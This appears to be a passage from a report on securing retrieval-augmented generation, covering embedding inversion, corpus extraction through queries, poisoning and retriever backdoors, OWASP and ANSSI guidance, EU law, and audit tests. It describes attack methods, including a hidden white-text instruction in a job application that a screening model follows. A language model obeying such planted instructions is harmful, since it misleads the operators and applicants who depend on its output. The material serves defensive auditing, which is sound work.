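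These figures aren't enough to rank the models by safety. The attacks recovered more text from longer vectors, but the three models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell whether length is the cause. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and didn't measure how often it recovered names or numbers, which may be what an attacker wants most. The texts were also only about one sentence long. A typical RAG passage is many times longer but is stored in a vector of the same size, so exact recovery should be much rarer, although even a few recovered facts could be damaging.

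The attack needs modest computing resources. Training the two models for OpenAI's embedder took about 62 hours on five graphics cards and used public web passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes a method for attackers who can't query the target embedder, so choosing an obscure or private model isn't a reliable defence.

Adding random noise to stored vectors is a common protection, and *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reviews several ways of doing it. Noise also moves the vectors of passages away from those of the questions they answer, so stronger protection tends to worsen retrieval. Another proposal is to multiply all the vectors by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling every vector back to length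 1. It is safest to give a vector database the same access controls as the documents, whichever embedder produced the vectors.

### Extracting the corpus by asking questions

An attacker who can't reach the database may still be able to query the system. In an extraction attack, they send many queries to make it retrieve and repeat confidential passages. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, February 2026) compared six such attacks on four collections, including medical conversations and the Enron emails. It used three embedders: the small MiniLM, the medium-sized GTE-base and the larger BGE-large.

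They measured the retrieval stage separately from the language model's response:

$$\mathrm{EE^R}=\frac{\text{different target passages retrieved}}{\text{all passages retrieved, counting repeats}}$$

If 100 queries return ten passages each, and 400 of those 1,000 results are distinct target passages, the score is 40%. This measures how efficiently an attack explores the corpus, not what share of the corpus the attacker obtains.

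The choice of embedding model mattered most for an attack that tunes its queries to a particular model. This attack explored the Enron emails well when the attacker and the system used the same model, but much less well when they used different ones. Its queries are strings of tokens rather than ordinary language, chosen for their positions in one model's embedding space, and those positions mostly don't carry over to another model's. Two attacks that use natural-language queries worked about equally well in either case. Choosing a less predictable embedding model therefore hinders the first kind of attacker but not someone who asks ordinary-looking questions.

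Operators can also refuse to return any passage whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. In the benchmark, this lowered the tuned attack's average score from 60.9% to 24.0%, but the score of one natural-language attack rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, probably because the threshold also reduced the number of passages in the denominator. Raising the threshold to a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all extraction, but the system also missed many passages that legitimate users needed.

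A similarity threshold that suits one embedder can be useless with another. In the earlier test of position bias, matching questions and documents had an average similarity of about 0.64 with one version of a small Qwen3 model and about 0.52 with another version of the same model. A threshold of 0.6 would let most of those documents through with the first version and block most with the second.

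## How retrieval components are audited

OWASP and others publish lists of controls for retrieval systems, but an auditor has to turn most of them into tests. An operator also needs to know which tests can show that a system is safe and which can only find specific faults.

### What the guidance asks for

On 17 November 2026, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published a guide to RAG security, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems and the risks of connecting them to outside sources of information, including how a system selects from those sources. In its presentation of the guide, ANSSI writes that attackers already exploit some of the published attacks on RAG components, though it names no cases there. This goes further than ANSSI's review of threats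 in 2025, which described the injection of false information at query time only as a possibility.

ANSSI's general guide from 2024, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, does not cover data quality or model performance, so a company could follow all of it and still run an assistant that retrieves the wrong passages.

OWASP gives its advice on retrieval in its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses. Invicti says the entry's scope didn't change in 2026, and Eric identifies its core controls as fine-grained access rights and a vector database that enforces them. The previous edition, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, lists four groups of controls: permissions, checks on data and its sources, review of combined datasets, and logs.

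*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) matches 11 risks with 13 countermeasures in a matrix. It marks seven countermeasures as relevant to corpus poisoning, including access limits, input validation, a similarity threshold and reranking. The matrix doesn't show how much each countermeasure helps. In the tests of defences, for example, rerankers stopped most CorruptRAG attacks but few attacks tuned to the reranker.

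| Subject | OWASP's entry | Ammann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read what | Fine-grained permissions, with separate data for different groups of users | A login system with permissions for each user and document |
| Checks on documents | Accept data only from trusted and verified sources; audit the collection regularly | Detect and reject malicious documents and prompts |
| Records | Detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter | Service monitoring, as part of evaluation |
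| Tampered embedder | Belongs to OWASP's separate supply-chain entry | Not among the 11 risks |
| Bias in ranking | Not covered | Not covered |

The two lists agree most closely on access rights. They don't specify what counts as a trusted source or how often "regularly" means. EchoLeak began with an email from outside the company, so even a colleague's inbox, which might seem trustworthy, can contain an attack. Neither list sets a minimum recall or a maximum attack success rate. This is reasonable because a canteen assistant and a hospital assistant need different limits, but it leaves operators to choose and justify their own.

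Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition also has an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks. These frameworks include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. A compliance team can use the appendix to file a risk under the framework it already follows, but it still has to check whether the controls work.

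### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

These terms fit RAG imperfectly. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, and a RAG corpus isn't training data. A planted passage fits better under inputs designed to cause a mistake. In an OWASP example, a job applicant hides an instruction in white text on a white background, and the screening system's language model follows it. An altered embedder could count as model poisoning, although the Act refers to pre-trained components "used in training", and many operators use an embedder without training anything.

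As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists by name, such as recruitment. Operators therefore need to check which date is now in force. Most company assistants that answer questions about leave or travel expenses probably aren't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to them.

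Since 11 September 2026, the European Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital components to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A false passage in a company's own files is usually not a flaw in a product, so it would rarely trigger a report. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems …*, notes that the duty also isn't aimed at AI agents with too much freedom to act, a risk that OWASP moved from sixth to third place in 2026.

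### Recording the parts and the people who can write

An audit starts with an inventory, because a test result applies only to the system tested. ANSSI reports that participants in a crisis exercise for the Paris AI summit concluded that monitoring should rest on a complete map of the system's components, including RAG. For the embedder and the reranker, the auditor records who published the model, where the company got its copy, the exact version and a checksum. The auditor also records the passage size, any prefixes such as "query:", the type of index, and *k*. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists joint international work on software bills of materials, which are standard inventories of this kind.

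When the model is hosted, the auditor has no file to compute a checksum for, but can embed 50 fixed sentences, store the vectors, and embed the same sentences again every week. Tiny numerical differences are normal, but a clear shift means the provider has changed the model. This check would miss a change that affects only a few trigger questions.

The inventory should also list every outside company that receives text. Ammann and colleagues point out that the whole dataset passes through the embedding step, whereas only a few passages at a time go to the language model. A company that can't run its own embedder could replace names with placeholders before sending the text and restore them in the answer. The placeholders may make it harder for the retriever to distinguish between people, so the recall test should use the altered text.

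The auditor next lists everyone who can write to the corpus. Editing rights on the main folder are easy to look up, but text can also enter indirectly through a customer's support ticket, a supplier's PDF, a calendar invitation or a web page that a program copies every night. In OWASP's recruitment example, every applicant can write to the corpus. For each route, the auditor notes who can use it, whether anyone reviews the text before indexing, and whether the system keeps the source's name with each passage. OWASP also recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden text. The auditor can test the extraction tool by submitting a file with a harmless hidden sentence and searching the index for it.

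The list should also include people who can overwrite the stored vectors, because they could move a genuine passage up or down the ranking without changing its text.

### Permissions before ranking

*Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant when bonuses are paid. The assistant retrieves a passage from a compensation review meant only for the personnel department, because it is one of the closest matches to the question. The system raises no alert, since every component has worked as designed.

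Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, an article on vector database security, recommends two separate gates. An authorisation gate excludes every passage the user may not read, and a similarity gate ranks the rest. In some systems, the application instead searches the whole shared index and then removes forbidden results, so any program that calls the search but skips the removal exposes those results.

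Filtering after the search can also leave too few results. Suppose a user is allowed to read 2,500 of 100,000 passages, or one in 40, and the index fetches the 40 nearest passages before the filter removes any. If the permitted passages are evenly spread, one remains on average, although the search was meant to return ten. Kumar warns that a search can silently return one row instead of ten. A database can enforce permissions correctly and still have this problem, because many fast indexes fetch a fixed number of neighbours before applying the filter. The user sees an incomplete answer and can't tell that nine more passages they were allowed to read never reached the language model.

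The auditor needs two tests. The first checks that forbidden passages never appear in a user's results. The second checks that the system finds the most relevant permitted passages. For a few dozen questions, the auditor calculates the similarity of every passage each test user is permitted to see, which is slow but exact. The system's top ten should nearly match the ten most similar permitted passages. For the most sensitive boundaries, Kumar recommends physically separating the groups' data so that a search for one group doesn't run over another's.

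Systems that serve several customers from one database need the same test between customers. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) describes a minimal version in which the tester puts a distinctive document into customer A's index, logs in as customer B, and searches for it. Setting a filter to "customer B" by hand isn't enough, because that skips the login process, where the mistake may be. According to the blog, most teams check that customers can find their own data and almost none check that they can't find anyone else's, though this is one practitioner's impression rather than a survey result. The blog also notes that the vector database Weaviate can separate customers' data well, but only if the operator switches the feature on and every read and write carries the right customer key.

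### Recall on the organisation's own questions

Public benchmarks don't use the system's own documents, so the auditor collects a few hundred questions from the system's log. The sample should include questions that the assistant declined to answer, since failed searches may have caused some of those refusals.

To measure a retriever's recall, reviewers have to mark the relevant passages for each question, but they can't read a million passages. If they look only at what the current retriever returned, they won't see what it missed, and its recall will look perfect. A better method is to pool the top 50 results from the current retriever, a second embedder and a keyword search, and have subject experts mark the pooled passages. Recall measured this way is still somewhat too high, because all three searches can miss the same passage.

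With 200 questions that each have one relevant passage, a recall at 10 of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not to rank two good embedders. To compare them, the auditor should count only the questions on which they differ. If one embedder finds 14 passages that the other misses and misses five that the other finds, two equally good embedders would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

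An average can also hide poor results for one group of users. The auditor should calculate recall separately for each language, department and type of document. Tang and colleagues found worse rankings for questions with features of African American Language, which an overall figure wouldn't have revealed.

When recall is low, comparing the index's results with an exact search over all passages helps find the cause. If only the exact search finds the relevant passage, adjusting the index may be enough. If neither finds it, either the embedder ranks the passage too low or the program split the answer across two passages before indexing.

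### Tests for bias

In a matched-passage test, the auditor takes real passages from the corpus and makes a second version of each that differs in one feature. A human resources department might shorten the passage, move the answer to the end, or replace a man's name with a woman's. Fayyaz and colleagues measured how consistently a retriever preferred one version. To find out whether the preference affects what users get, the auditor should also put each version into a copy of the corpus in turn and record its rank. If *k* is five, a passage that falls from second to fourth place still reaches the language model, but one that falls from fourth to ninth doesn't.

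Swapping the embedder shows whether its preferences change answers. The auditor embeds the corpus with a second model from an unrelated developer, keeps the language model and prompt fixed, and asks both systems the same questions. Because language models often word an answer differently each time, the auditor also runs the original system twice as a baseline. If 10 of 200 answers differ in substance between the two baseline runs and 46 differ after the swap, most of those 46 probably reflect the change of embedder. People then read the differing answers and judge whether one system favors a supplier, a group or a point of view.

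Swapping one embedder for another doesn't show which is neutral, and both may share a bias. Kim and colleagues found that even a neutral embedder wouldn't guarantee balanced answers. The comparison mainly reduces the number of answers people have to read.

Comparing two embedders can also reveal tampering. Two good embedders usually share some of their top ten passages for a question, so an auditor can flag the questions where they share none. Most of these will have an innocent explanation, such as an unusual abbreviation, but a triggered backdoor would look the same.

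### Planting marked documents

To test resistance to poisoning, the auditor plants harmless false claims in a copy of the system. They choose 100 unimportant facts, such as the name of a meeting room or the colour of visitors' badges, and write one document for each, giving a false version of the fact. Every document contains an invented code that occurs nowhere else, so a program can recognise the document in the retrieved results. The auditor asks the system about each fact before and after adding the documents.

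Here is an invented result:

| Outcome after planting | Questions |
|---|---|
| The system didn't retrieve the marked document | 35 |
| The system retrieved it, and the answer stayed correct | 40 |
| The system retrieved it and gave the false answer | 25 |

The system retrieved the document for 65% of the questions, and the false claim changed 25% of all answers, or 38% of those for which the document was retrieved. An auditor who counted only false answers would report 25% and underestimate how exposed the system is. In the other 40 cases where the document was retrieved, only the language model kept the answer correct, and a more persuasive text, such as one that calls the true answer outdated, might have changed it.

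The right repair also depends on which of the two counts is high. If the retrieval rate is high, the operator should tighten control over who can write to the corpus or add a reranker. If the retrieval rate is low but nearly every retrieved document changes the answer, the operator should look at the language model and its instructions.

The auditor should test several styles of document: a bare claim, a claimed update, a text that leaves out the question, and a claim split between two documents. Each of these got past at least one defence in the experiments. People should read the changed answers and exclude any that mention the false claim only to reject it.

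A test on the live system is more realistic but could mislead employees. If the auditor needs one, only test accounts should be able to retrieve the marked documents, and someone has to keep a list of those documents so they can be removed afterwards.

### What 300 clean results show

Suppose the auditor puts a marked document in the board's folder and asks 300 questions from an ordinary employee's account. None of them retrieves it. If the true retrieval rate were *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

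$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

So the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other probe counts, dividing three by the count gives nearly the same limit as the full formula.

| Probes, none of which retrieves the document | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

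Even with a limit of 1%, the board's document could be retrieved almost 200 times a month if employees ask 20,000 similar questions in that time.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter and that each is an independent trial. If the auditor wrote ten questions and had a language model reword each one 30 times, the retriever will probably treat all versions of a question alike. The effective sample is then closer to ten than to 300, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. If all the questions concern holidays, the result is not evidence about questions on redundancies.

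Zero retrievals can also mean that the document was never close to any question. The auditor should ask the same 300 questions from a director's account, which has permission to read the folder. If the director's searches retrieve the document 240 times, only those 240 questions test the permission check, and the limit for them is about 1.2%. If the director's searches never retrieve it either, the test provides no evidence about permissions.

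Permission faults are rarely random. A rule may work for every employee except those who changed departments last month, and 10,000 questions from one account wouldn't reveal that. Asking 20 questions from each of 15 accounts is a better way to look for such faults than asking all 300 from one. If someone retrieves a confidential board document they aren't allowed to read, that single retrieval proves there is a fault, and no statistics are needed.

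### Logs and deleted texts

An operator can trace a false answer only if the system recorded which passages the language model received. A useful log entry includes the question, the user, the time, each retrieved passage's identifier, version, score and rank, and the versions of the embedder and language model. If the system uses a reranker, the log should include the rankings before and after reranking. Kumar also recommends being able to prove what an agent could access, which requires a record of the user's permissions at the time.

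Auditors can use logs to find an attack that nobody has complained about. A weekly list of the passages retrieved for the widest range of subjects could expose a document that a backdoor promotes, such as the article about Pavia Cathedral in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The list would also include harmless general pages, so a person has to review it.

OWASP asks for logs that nobody can alter, which conflicts with the need to delete documents. If the log contains the full text of each retrieved passage, it keeps text that the company has deleted everywhere else. The log can instead hold an identifier and a checksum of each passage. An investigator can then confirm that a given text was the one retrieved, but can't read the passage if every copy has been deleted. The operator has to decide whether full deletion or a readable record matters more, and how long to keep users' questions,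 which may also be confidential.

Deleting a file doesn't necessarily remove it from the index. Copies can remain in the vector index, the keyword index, automatically generated summaries, and backups. Eric reports an experiment in which a language model kept reading the text of a poisoned document after it was withdrawn, until the corpus was rebuilt. ConfusedPilot exploited a similar gap with a cache.

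To test deletion, the auditor removes the marked documents at the source and repeats every question that had retrieved them, once immediately and then at intervals, to measure how long they stay available. Searching the index directly for the invented codes is a stricter check, because a passage can still be stored without appearing in any user's top ten results. The embeddings must be deleted too, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from them. Ammann and colleagues recommend giving embeddings the same protection as the original data for this reason.

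### Repeating the audit

A new embedder calls for a new audit, but smaller changes can also alter the results. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the embedder bias that balanced one language model's answers would have skewed another's, so an audit done with one model may not hold for another. Changing the passage size changes every vector, and importing many documents adds candidates for each place in the top-k.

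Running every test after each change would take too long for most teams. They could automate the recall questions, the permission probes and the deletion check and run those each time, but run the tests that need human readers only when the embedder or language model is replaced. The questions should change from time to time, because developers who always see the same ones will tune the system to them. Even when nothing has changed, on average one in 20 statistical tests with a 5% threshold will signal a change, so teams should repeat a single failed test before replacing anything.

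Outsiders can run only part of this procedure. NewsGuard and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue audited real chatbots by asking them questions and counting false answers and links. They couldn't see which passages the chatbots had retrieved but not cited, or how those passages were ranked. An operator can see both, but has a good reason not to publish the findings, because they would show attackers where to plant a document.

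### What an audit can miss

A retriever backdoor with an unknown trigger can pass every test above. The auditor's chance of noticing it depends mainly on how often the trigger occurs in the test questions. In the trivia sample used by Xu and colleagues, eight questions in 1,000 contained the trigger word. A random sample of 300 such questions has about a 91% chance of including at least one. But one bad result among 300 lowers average recall by only a third of a percentage point, so the auditor would have to examine individual failures to find it. If the trigger is a single question that accounts for one in 100,000 of the questions people ask, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

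The auditor could look for triggers by inserting words into ordinary questions and checking for unusually large changes in the results. Trying 50,000 words in 20 questions each takes a million searches, which the server that Karpukhin and colleagues used in 2020 could process in about 17 minutes, not counting the time to embed the questions. Trying every two-word combination would take the same server more than a year and a half. If the trigger is a whole question, the number of possibilities is practically unlimited. Even the single-word test might fail, since ordinary words also change the results and a careful attacker could make the backdoor's effect look similar.

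An audit also cannot cover documents that arrive the next day, or a bias that nobody thought to test. Passing tests with known attacks is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who studies it first. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. For an assistant that looks up suppliers' bank details, this could mean that an employee has to confirm the account number with the supplier by telephone before paying, even if the retriever looked reliable in the last audit.
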